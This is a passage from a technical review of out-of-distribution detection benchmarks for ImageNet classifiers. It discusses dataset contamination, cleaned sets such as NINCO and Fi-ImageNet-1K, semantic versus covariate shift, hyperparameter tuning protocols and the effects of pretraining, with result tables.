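Cleaning can also change which detector performs better. With a ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, relative cosine had a slightly worse FPR95 than MSP on the full Places sample (59.0% against 58.3%) but a better one on the cleaned images (30.7% against 35.9%). The cleaned sample has only about 150 images, so a gap of 5 points amounts to about eight of them. The large drops in FPR95 after cleaning are much firmer evidence than small changes in rank.

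Correcting old results with the formula requires a value for $a$, which has to be guessed unless someone inspects the images each detector accepted, and a wrong guess has a large effect. For MSP on Places, assuming that $a$ is 0.95 gives an estimated true FPR95 of 7%, while the cleaned images gave 39.9%. Bitterwolf and colleagues have released the 2,715 OOD images that remained from eleven of the older sets after the audit, so anyone who wants to keep using those sets can test on these images instead.

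### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace the contaminated sets. They looked at all 5,879 images themselves instead of hiring outside annotators.

They first chose classes that were varied, difficult and clearly outside ImageNet-1K. Of the 64 classes, 35 come from Species, 7 from a food dataset and 3 from Places. The others come from smaller collections, ImageNet-21K and websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. Most classes have about 100 images, but the smallest, a kind of clam, has 31.

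Bitterwolf and colleagues compared each class's definition with those of the ID classes, using WordNet, the iNaturalist taxonomy and Wikipedia. ImageNet classes often have several names, and an image can fit one without fitting the others. The orangutan class, for example, lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the first name, but they don't count it as OOD, because a classifier that calls it an orangutan isn't wrong. They do count a northern elephant seal as OOD. It resembles a sea lion, which is an ID class, but it has no external ears and belongs to a different group.

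They then removed every image in which an ID object was even partly visible, and every image where they weren't sure. Each image appeared next to a ViT's five most likely ID classes, to help them remember the 1,000 classes. They also removed images that didn't show the labelled object, such as wildlife photographs of tracks or remains.

The cleaned images are still hard. With a ViT, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which classifiers confused with bagels. A network trained on the right classes can distinguish the seals, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K classified 92% of the same images as fur seals. In cases like these, a high FPR95 reflects a real failure to separate two classes.

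NINCO's careful selection also has drawbacks. Its 64 classes are not a random sample of what a classifier might encounter, and Bitterwolf and colleagues say that no such sample is possible. The ViT's suggestions may have made the inspectors more likely to notice objects that a ViT can recognise than ones it misses. The inspectors also discarded any picture containing an object from a known class, so NINCO probably has more photographs of a single, isolated object than an ordinary set of photographs would.

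### When an image shows both known and unknown objects

One of the audit's examples shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that isn't in ImageNet-1K, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ID class. The ViT predicted "orange" and accepted the image as ID, while the ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the ViT correct because they define an image as OOD only if it contains no ID object, even in the background.

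There is also a reasonable case that a detector should flag this picture, if its purpose is to flag pictures that the classifier can't deal with. Someone who submits a photograph of a bat wants to know about the bat. The answer "orange" correctly names something in the picture, but it doesn't identify the bat, and in a wildlife survey it would put a wrong entry in the records. On this view, the ResNet-50 did the right thing, although not because it had recognised that the bat was unknown.

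It can be hard to decide which object is the subject of an image. A bat that fills the frame clearly is, but a street scene or a laid table may not have a subject. The opposite rule, that any unknown object makes an image OOD, would be no better, because ImageNet-1K's photographs often contain things outside its 1,000 classes and a detector following that rule would have to reject many ordinary ID images. With the strict definition, two people don't have to agree on what the photographer meant to show.

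The dispute also matters only for images with an unknown main subject and a known object elsewhere. Categorical contamination is hardly in question, since a hayfield shows hay whichever definition one uses. Some incidental contamination is also unaffected, because the ID object is a prominent part of the scene or is the labelled thing itself, like the zebra in a picture labelled "striped". The audit doesn't give the number of images that do depend on the definition, so judging by the main subject would put the contamination of Places below 59.5%, but by an unknown amount.

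NINCO leaves these images out, so everything in it is OOD under either definition, which makes it suitable for comparing detectors. But it can't be used to test how a detector handles a bat in front of oranges, and users will submit pictures like that. That test would need a separate set of mixed images, with labels for both the main subject and the other objects. Researchers could then report how often a detector accepts these images and which object the classifier names, without having to count each acceptance as right or wrong.

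## Choosing which differences a benchmark tests

A test set without contamination can still give misleading results if its images differ from the ID images in more than their classes. Suppose the ID images are ordinary daytime photographs and the OOD images are grey night pictures of unknown animals from a trail camera. A detector could reach a perfect AUROC by rejecting every grey image, but it would then also reject the same camera's night pictures of known animals.

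### New classes and new appearances

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, separate the two kinds of difference. An image's semantic attributes $Y_S$, such as the shape of a bird's beak, determine its class. Its covariate attributes $Y_C$, such as lighting or drawing style, can vary while the class stays the same. Semantic shift and covariate shift are changes in how these attributes are distributed:

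$$p_{\text{test}}(Y_S) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{test}}(Y_C) \neq p_{\text{train}}(Y_C)$$

Their example is a self-driving car whose vision system has learned to recognise cars in daylight. A bicycle is a semantic shift, and a car at night is a covariate shift. The first formula, read literally, also covers a change in how common the known classes are, but OOD detection is only concerned with classes missing from training.

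Many large test sets mix the two shifts. The Places images, for example, show scenes outside ImageNet-1K's classes, but they also come from a different collection. A detector that separates them from ImageNet photographs may be responding to either difference.

The two shifts can affect different parts of a network. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the largest activation after each of its four main blocks. Images of the other six CIFAR-10 classes produced activations much like those for ID images in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. House numbers from SVHN produced very different activations in the early blocks, which respond mostly to edges and textures, but their activations in the later blocks were more like those for ID images.

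### Three ways to choose the unknown classes

The usual way to limit covariate shift is to take the OOD images from ImageNet-21K, because they were collected in the same way as the ImageNet-1K images. The benchmark's designers then have to choose which ImageNet-21K classes to use.

In 2022, Vaze and colleagues introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which groups unseen classes by their WordNet distance from the training classes, with distant classes in the easy set and close ones in the hard set. On the full sets, this distance seems to make little difference to detection. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L with 21 post-hoc detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 30.0% on SSB-easy and 33.1% on SSB-hard.

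But both sets contain many ID images, the easy set more than the hard one. On the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, the lowest FPR95 was 7.3% for the easy set and 24.0% for the hard one. WordNet distance does appear to predict difficulty, and contamination had hidden most of the difference. The cleaned samples have only 151 and 208 images, but the 17-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

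Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) relied more on manual selection to build *ImageNet-OOD*. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K, along with every class above or below them in WordNet. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable.

Another rule accounts for classifiers that learn broader categories than their class names suggest. If the only ID classes were "dog" and "vehicle", the network might learn to tell animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as an unusual animal instead of something new. Yang and colleagues used WordNet to find the broadest categories that would still separate the ID classes, and excluded other classes in those categories.

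They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye. This ruled out "viola", which looks like a violin, and "aqualung", whose images nearly all show a scuba diver. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes.

This careful selection makes ImageNet-OOD narrower. It has no unknown animals or plants, although about 400 of ImageNet-1K's classes are animals, and the rule about broad categories removes many objects closely related to known ones. A good result on ImageNet-OOD is therefore weak evidence that a detector would flag an unknown dog breed.

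Galil and colleagues introduced a third approach in 2023, which sets the difficulty separately for each classifier. They rank candidate ImageNet-21K classes by how confident the classifier is about their images, then build a series of test sets from easy to hard. This avoids a weakness of ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fooled one ResNet-50 and may be easy for another network.

The drawback is that two classifiers are tested on different classes at the same level of difficulty, so a difference between their results may come from the images. If a classifier's own confidence determines which classes are hard, the ranking can also favour feature-based detectors over confidence scores such as MSP, which will do especially badly on the hardest sets. Ranking the classes does not remove ambiguous ones. Yang and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes "basin", whose images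 often look the same as those of the ImageNet-1K class "lakeside".

### Newer detectors against MSP

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, which is also fairly clean but comes from a different source. These are the average AUROCs:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
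| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Largest cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O and trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beats MSP by as much as a point on ImageNet-OOD, and three are at least 15 points worse.

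The table alone doesn't prove that covariate shift produced the earlier gains, because the two test sets also contain different classes. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions. They split each set into 100 groups by the images' distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a network trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the known classes in ImageNet-R better than the unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD.

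The problem is clearer with ImageNet-R, which has drawings of known classes, as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD, which has photographs of unknown classes, as the OOD set. A detector of new classes should score the drawings higher. MSP had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors, at 48.0%. Energy had 38.9% and ViM had 35.9%. All three are below chance, so these detectors scored a photograph above a drawing more often than the reverse.

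Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to make some detectors rank it much lower against OOD images. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored one photograph of an ostrich above 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored it above 95.3% of the OOD images. That share fell to 83.7% with energy and to about 61% with ViM and ReAct.

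Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a ResNet-50 and SSB. They tested covariate and semantic shift separately, and in the covariate tests a detector had to flag altered images of known classes. MaxLogit beat MSP by 3.3 AUROC points on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, and by 6.2 points on ImageNet-R. On SSB-easy and SSB-hard, its lead was about 0.1 points or less. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores sensitive to the size of the features, such as MaxLogit and energy, show promise at scale, though on ImageNet their advantage is almost entirely in detecting altered images.

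Their study also covers Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to a collection of outlier images. On CIFAR-10, it raised MSP's average AUROC over six OOD sets from 93.41% to 98.57%. On ImageNet-1K, the result depended on the outliers, as these AUROCs with MaxLogit show:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 67.92% | 86.71% | 80.28% | 75.05% |
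| Places as outliers | 61.77% | 80.53% | 82.42% | 75.58% |
| YFCC15M as outliers | 64.12% | 82.01% | 79.37% | 72.55% |

YFCC15M, a varied collection of 15 million online photographs, made every result worse. Wang and colleagues found that the CIFAR outliers had features similar to those of the OOD test images, which largely explains the method's success there. Outliers that represent everything outside 1,000 classes are much harder to find.

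The finding that nothing beats MSP on semantic shift needs updating, because neither study included Mahalanobis++ or its relative version. In 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, which used OOD images from ImageNet-1K itself, relative Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 than MSP on all eight classifiers. The improvement averaged about 8 points. It was still 5.6 points on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, so large-scale pre-training can't be the only reason.

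### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers often divide OOD test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divide them by content. They count Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 as near because, like CIFAR-10, they show individual objects, and they count digits, textures and scenes as far.

With 1,000 ID classes, image content is less useful for deciding whether a test set is near-OOD or far-OOD. A photograph of a forest is very different from one of a dog but similar to one of a lakeside, and ImageNet-1K has both dog and lakeside classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues therefore sort test sets by how well existing detectors do on them, calling the sets with low AUROCs near-OOD and the others far-OOD.

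Their observation that near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection is informative for CIFAR, but for ImageNet it follows from how they sorted the sets. The groups are still useful for comparing detectors, because a set's average difficulty doesn't determine which detector will do best on it. For example, ViM beats energy on far-OOD images and loses to it on near-OOD ones, which doesn't follow from the sorting.

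Measured difficulty also depends on the classifier. The following table shows the lowest FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues found with any of their 21 detectors. The last column uses the cleaned samples, except for NINCO, which was clean from the start:

| Test set | Group | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | EVA02-L, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 73.1% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| NINCO | near | 59.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
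| OpenImage-O | far | 44.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | far | 33.7% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | far | 31.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

For the ResNet-50, the groups are in the expected order. For EVA02-L, Textures is harder than NINCO, although Textures is in the far group. Removing images that show a known class restores the expected order, which suggests that most of EVA02-L's apparent failures on Textures come from accepting such images. Sorting datasets by measured difficulty can therefore place a contaminated dataset in the near group.

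### Altered images that a detector should accept

Full-spectrum evaluation, the test in which MOS's performance dropped least, includes covariate shift by adding covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID set. For ImageNet-1K, these are 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, drawings and other renditions of objects from ImageNet-R, and newly collected photographs from ImageNetV2.

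Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors. GradNorm and SHE held up better than MSP on far-OOD images. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make all classes equally probable, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. These are the AUROCs with a ResNet-50:

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
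|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |

The full-spectrum figure is an average of two AUROCs, one for ordinary ID images and one for altered ones. If $w$ is the share of ordinary images in the ID set, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{altered}}$$

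The ID set has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones, so $w$ is about 0.47. For MSP's AUROC to fall from 76.02% to 60.79%, its AUROC on the altered images alone must be about 47%, close to the 48.0% that Yang and colleagues measured with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD. MSP therefore ranks an altered image of a known object below a near-OOD image slightly more than half the time.

Training on more varied images helps in some cases. AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test by 2.4 points for MSP and 8.5 for SHE. On far-OOD images, it raised AUROC by 2.3 points for MSP but did not change it for SHE.

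Whether a detector should accept every altered image may depend on its purpose. The ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.18% of the ordinary ID images but only 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID set. If a detector had a perfect full-spectrum score, the classifier would therefore mislabel almost half of the images it accepted. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting such images also discards correct predictions. Their argument is a good reason for the test if the aim is to find new classes. Someone who wants to avoid wrong labels might prefer the detector to reject a dog that the classifier can't recognise.

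Wang and colleagues also acknowledge this tension, since their covariate tests count rejecting an altered image as a success. The same decisions can therefore make a detector look good in their benchmark and bad in a full-spectrum one.

### Synthetic images and untrained networks

NINCO includes a set of synthetic "unit-tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on parts of their software. The images are plain colours, noise and simple patterns that clearly belong to no ImageNet class. They differ from ID photographs in every respect, so passing is no evidence that a detector can recognise new classes. But a failure can reveal a serious fault that a test made up only of photographs could miss, as when the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black image on a ConvNeXt.

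It makes sense to report results on photographs and synthetic images separately, because a single average can't show whether a detector has become better at finding unknown objects or has only stopped accepting computer-generated blobs as in-distribution. In the 2019 results of Hendrycks and colleagues, such blobs accounted for about half of MaxLogit's average gain on Places365.

Yang and colleagues used a different check, based on a network with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned any classes, so no image is more ID than another and the AUROC should be about 50%. They tested five untrained ResNet-50s with seven detectors. On ImageNet-OOD, the results were close to chance. But the detectors tended to rate strongly blurred photographs as OOD, and they rated noisy ones as more ID than ordinary photographs.

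The same check could be useful for any new OOD set. If an untrained network can separate the set's images from those in ImageNet-1K, the two sets must differ in simple properties such as sharpness or contrast. A result near 50% is weaker evidence, because a trained network may detect differences in style that an untrained one doesn't.

### Unknown objects in ImageNet's own validation set

Fi-ImageNet-1K, presented by Rozumnyi and colleagues in September 2026, takes the idea of a common source further than SSB or ImageNet-OOD by using mislabelled validation images. One image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

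The starting point was ReImageNet, a 2026 project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as outside ImageNet-1K and 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had two experienced annotators examine each of these images independently, with several kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
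- the original label
- the ImageNet-1K classes that a vision-language model found most similar
- the classes that people often confuse with the original label

The annotators could call an image OOD only if they could name what it showed and saw no object from any ImageNet-1K class. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed. Of the images, 655 were OOD, 962 showed an ImageNet-1K class, and 980 were ambiguous.

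The 655 images cover 522 different things, and 58% show animals. In 358 of them, the object is closely related to the class in the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". Others are different kinds of mistakes, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

These images are much harder than those in earlier clean sets. The table gives the lowest FPR95 for any of the 21 post-hoc detectors:

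| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

The best result, 64.4%, came from DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters that learned its features without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of it. They tried 22 more classifiers, and none did better.

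ImageNet-OOD also comes from the ImageNet collection, and EVA02-L does almost as well on it as on NINCO, so a common source can't be the main reason for the difficulty. How close the unknown objects are to known classes probably matters more, but the images that aren't close relatives are hard too. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used MCM with eight vision-language models, it accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the rest, compared with 60.9% on NINCO.

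The set's 655 images are enough to compare test sets but too few to rank the best detectors reliably. The 95% margin of error for an FPR95 is below 4 points, far less than EVA02-L's 48-point gap between NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1K. As a check, Rozumnyi and colleagues repeatedly drew 655 images from each of the other test sets, and the results typically varied by less than 2 points. The top two detectors, however, differ by at most 2.8 points on any of the eight main classifiers. Most of the 522 categories have only one image, so the set can't reliably show which categories a detector misses. NINCO is better for that because most of its classes have about 100 images.

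The selection of images is a more serious limitation. The people who originally checked ImageNet's labels mistakenly accepted all of these images, which make up 1.3% of the validation set. They therefore represent the unknown objects that people are most likely to confuse with a known class. An FPR95 of 65% on these unusually difficult cases doesn't measure the share of all unknown images that a detector would accept.

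Similar mistakes probably occur in the training images, which went through much the same labelling process. At the same 1.3% rate, nearly 17,000 training images would be mislabelled. If some training photographs labelled "weasel" show tayras, the classifier has learned to label tayras as weasels, and its detector is less likely to reject them. Part of the high FPR95 could then come from wrong training labels rather than the detectors. Retraining a classifier without the mislabelled images would test this, but Rozumnyi and colleagues used existing classifiers.

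The annotators saw suggestions from AI models, so the set may favour objects that such models can name. The work is a preprint, and Rozumnyi and colleagues plan to release the images only after it is accepted, so other researchers can't yet check the labels or repeat the tests.

### Does a classifier's doubt answer the right question?

In 2025, Li and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Detectors such as MSP measure how uncertain a classifier is, and detectors such as Mahalanobis measure how unusual an image's features are, but neither measures whether the image belongs to a known class. A blurred photo of a beagle can make a classifier uncertain even though the image is ID. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that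 distinguish the two animals.

According to Li and colleagues, larger models and more training data don't remove this mismatch, because the training task still doesn't require the network to represent everything that would identify an unknown object. They also find that generative models, which estimate how probable an image is without using classes, have fundamental limitations of their own. Zhang and colleagues left generative detectors out of their benchmark because no one had yet shown that one works at the scale of ImageNet.

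One could reply that many users do care about the classifier's uncertainty. Failure detection aims to reject every image that the classifier gets wrong, whether it shows a known class or an unknown one, so an uncertain prediction for a blurred beagle is worth rejecting. Yang and colleagues also scored their nine detectors on failure detection, and MSP came first on all five pairs of test sets. With ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for MaxLogit.

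This reverses the order for new-class detection, where MaxLogit led by 0.7 points on the same images. Yang and colleagues found that the two detectors rank the OOD images almost identically. MaxLogit's small lead comes from giving higher scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Those higher scores help when the goal is to accept all known classes but hurt when the goal is to catch mistakes. Benchmark designers therefore have to state which goal they are testing before they can say which detector is better.

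Failure detection answers only part of the objection, because a confident label for an aeroplane is also a failure, and MSP would miss it. Another reply is that a classifier with 1,000 classes needs far more varied features than one that only separates cats from dogs, so its features for an unknown object are more likely to be unusual. Results on clean images partly support this. EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 12.2% on the 2,715 cleaned images from older test sets, which would be hard to explain if its features had little to do with whether an object is known.

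This reply doesn't hold for Fi-ImageNet-1K, because to tell a tayra from a weasel, a network needs features that the 1,000 classes may never have required. Vision-language models seem to have many of these features, since they could separate most of the images once they had the right names to compare them with. That supports one of Li and colleagues' points, that a network can contain the information that identifies an unknown object even when a score based only on the known classes doesn't use it.

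## Tuning, pretraining and reporting

Suppose a detector's developers try 20 values of one setting, such as ReAct's ceiling, on a set of OOD images and publish the lowest FPR95. Even if nothing is wrong with the images, the published FPR95 is probably too low, because the developers used the test results to choose the setting.

### Settings chosen on the test images

Part of the error comes from chance. If the true FPR95 is 65% and the test set has 655 images, as Fi-ImageNet-1K does, a measured value is typically off by about 1.9 points. If all 20 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the lowest value would be about 3.5 points too low on average. In practice the effect is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same images and their errors are similar.

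A setting can also suit one kind of OOD image better than another. For example, a ceiling that works well for surface patterns may work badly for unknown animals, and testing on more surface patterns wouldn't reveal this.

In OpenOOD v1.5 (2023), Zhang and colleagues tune detectors on images separate from the test images. For ImageNet-1K, they use 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images as ID examples for tuning and keep the other 45,000 for testing. For OOD examples, they use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, chosen so that their classes don't overlap with those of the OOD test images. They then test each detector with the setting that gave the best AUROC on the tuning images. If a method involves training, they also use the tuning images to choose which saved version of the network to test.

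These tuning images may still not represent the unknown objects a detector will encounter. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test sets, so some tuning and test images share a source even though their classes differ. This could give a tuned detector a small advantage on OpenImage-O that it wouldn't have on other images.

Zhang and colleagues similarly require that methods that train on OOD images, such as Outlier Exposure, use training classes that don't overlap with the test classes. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, so a network could learn the "unknown" classes during training. For CIFAR, the new version starts from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes not in Tiny ImageNet, removes 203 related to CIFAR classes, and uses the other 597. For ImageNet-200, it uses the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside ImageNet-200. It has no outlier training set for ImageNet-1K itself, because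 images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find.

Outliers help most when they resemble the test images, even if the two share no classes. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, compared with 81.05% for MaxLogit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between the 597 outlier classes and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, Outlier Exposure reached 81.41%, below the 82.92% of relative Mahalanobis, which uses no outliers.

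### How much the choice matters

Zhang and colleagues warn that tuning on test images gives overoptimistic results, but they don't measure by how much. The 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues give some idea of how much selection can affect results. For EOE, they used whichever of three prompts did best on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The other two did only about as well as MCM, which uses no negative names. For NegLabel, they used 5,000 WordNet names instead of the default 10,000 because the shorter list did better on those images with seven of eight models. Both choices favour the competing methods, so they don't weaken the finding that Rozumnyi and colleagues' own list of generated relatives did better.

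Choosing the best detector separately for each test set has a similar effect. With the best of 21 detectors for each set, EVA02-L's FPR95 was 16.8 points higher on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on the next hardest set. The gap was 12.0 points with relative Mahalanobis++ on both. Users have to choose a detector before the unknown images arrive, so using the same detector on both sets is closer to real use.

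Using separate images for tuning doesn't entirely remove the problem, because results can still depend on which images are chosen. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on each of the tuning sets available to OpenOOD users. They found that FPR95 could vary enough between tuning sets to change how the detectors ranked.

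Their alternative needs only the classifier's training data. They leave out some classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and treat the omitted classes as OOD. With 1,000 classes, for example, they might train on 950 and use the other 50 for tuning. They repeat this with $N$ random choices of classes, draw $S$ sets of tuning images for each, and look for the settings $\phi$ with the lowest average loss:

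$$\ell(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} L\big(\phi;\, f_i,\, D^{\text{ID}}_{ij},\, D^{\text{OOD}}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the network from the $i$-th choice of classes, $D^{\text{ID}}_{ij}$ and $D^{\text{OOD}}_{ij}$ are its tuning images, and $L$ can be FPR95 or another measure of error. The original network, trained on all the classes, then uses these settings. Mondal and colleagues also tune the number of classes left out, because leaving out too few gives a poor sample of possible unknowns and leaving out too many produces a network unlike the original.

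They compared this with tuning on random noise or on ID images with small adversarial changes (pixel changes designed to increase the classifier's error). Neither was consistently best, and the results with noise depended heavily on its strength. Leaving out classes gave consistently better results for detectors with many settings, but made little difference for those with few. It also requires training several extra networks, which on ImageNet-1K takes a lot of computation just to tune a post-hoc detector.

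Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study how to reject both OOD images and likely misclassifications. They prove that no algorithm that learns only from ID data can be guaranteed to come close to the best solution for every possible distribution of ID and OOD images. Leaving out classes to simulate unknown images relies on real unknowns resembling the omitted classes. Franc and colleagues instead add unlabelled images recorded while the classifier is in use, some of which will be OOD.

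### ImageNet-200 as a cheaper test

Repeated training takes less compute on ImageNet-200 than on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 has the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R and uses the same OOD test sets as the ImageNet-1K benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it three times for each method, whereas their ImageNet-1K results come from a single ResNet-50.

For the 19 post-hoc detectors with results on both datasets, the rank correlation is 0.83 on near-OOD images and 0.76 on far-OOD images. Much of this agreement comes from four detectors that do very badly on both. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.66 and 0.52.

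The remaining changes in rank affect the choice of detector. On near-OOD images, MSP beats ASH on ImageNet-200 (83.34% against 82.38%), but ASH beats MSP on ImageNet-1K (78.17% against 76.02%) and ranks first of the 19. On far-OOD images, GradNorm rises from 15th to 6th. The two benchmarks also use different networks, so the extra 800 classes may not be the cause. ImageNet-200 is useful for discarding detectors that clearly fail, but the final comparison between good ones has to use ImageNet-1K.

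### Has the network seen the unknown classes?

A class that is not among the classifier's 1,000 labels can still have been in its pretraining data. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, for example, may have been trained on thousands of images labelled "fur seal". Testing it with fur seals then measures whether the detector can reject a class that the network once learned, which may be different from rejecting a new one.

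Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps. In 2023 Bitterwolf and colleagues found that MSP's FPR95 on NINCO tended to fall as classification accuracy rose, and most pretrained networks are more accurate. When they used the best detector for each network, those trained only on ImageNet-1K all did about equally well, while most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better. BiT-M combined with ViM beat every network without pretraining, even though BiT-M's accuracy is only 82%.

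Training on more data does not by itself make a model good at out-of-distribution detection. Four ViTs with CLIP pretraining and an EfficientNet trained on an additional 300 million images were among the most accurate classifiers in the comparison, but their detection results were surprisingly poor.

To look for an effect of prior exposure, Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO by whether its classes belong to ImageNet-21K. The averages over all 64 classes imply that 55 do and nine don't. Seven of their architectures come both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. This is how much lower the average FPR95 was with pretraining:

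| Detector | 55 classes in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.3 points | 13.9 points |

If prior exposure explained most of the benefit, pretraining should help much more with the 55 familiar classes than with the nine unfamiliar ones. It does with MSP, but with Mahalanobis it helps more with the unfamiliar classes, and with relative Mahalanobis there is no real difference. Better general features therefore probably account for much of the improvement. The evidence is limited, because nine classes are very few and the two groups differ in difficulty. Images of a class that has no label of its own in ImageNet-21K may also appear there under a broader label such as "animal".

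*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) reports a result that fits prior exposure better. Li and colleagues tested MSP on 54 models with ImageNet-1K as ID. Among models with an accuracy of about 75% or more, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD depended strongly on the pretraining data and could jump with almost no change in accuracy. They link the jump to the ImageNet-OOD images coming from ImageNet-21K. But a model that has seen more varied images also learns more varied features, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

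### When familiar images are harder to reject

Prior exposure can also make detection worse. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. Their familiar OOD images came from 30 ImageNet-1K classes, though not from the pretraining images themselves. The unfamiliar ones came from a low-resolution version of LSUN. These are MSP's AUROCs with a ResNet-50:

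| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unfamiliar images | Familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.73% | 90.34% | 95.77% |
| BYOL, no labels | 92.15% | 88.40% | 86.02% |
| SwAV, no labels | 91.93% | 86.52% | 81.05% |
| MoCo v2, no labels | 90.42% | 87.57% | 69.39% |

On familiar images, the network pre-trained with labels did 26 points better than MoCo v2, although their CIFAR-10 accuracy was almost the same. Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to how the features are arranged. Training with labels gathers the images of an ImageNet class into a compact cluster, outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to CIFAR classes. Training without labels leaves the same images more scattered, and some fall inside those regions.

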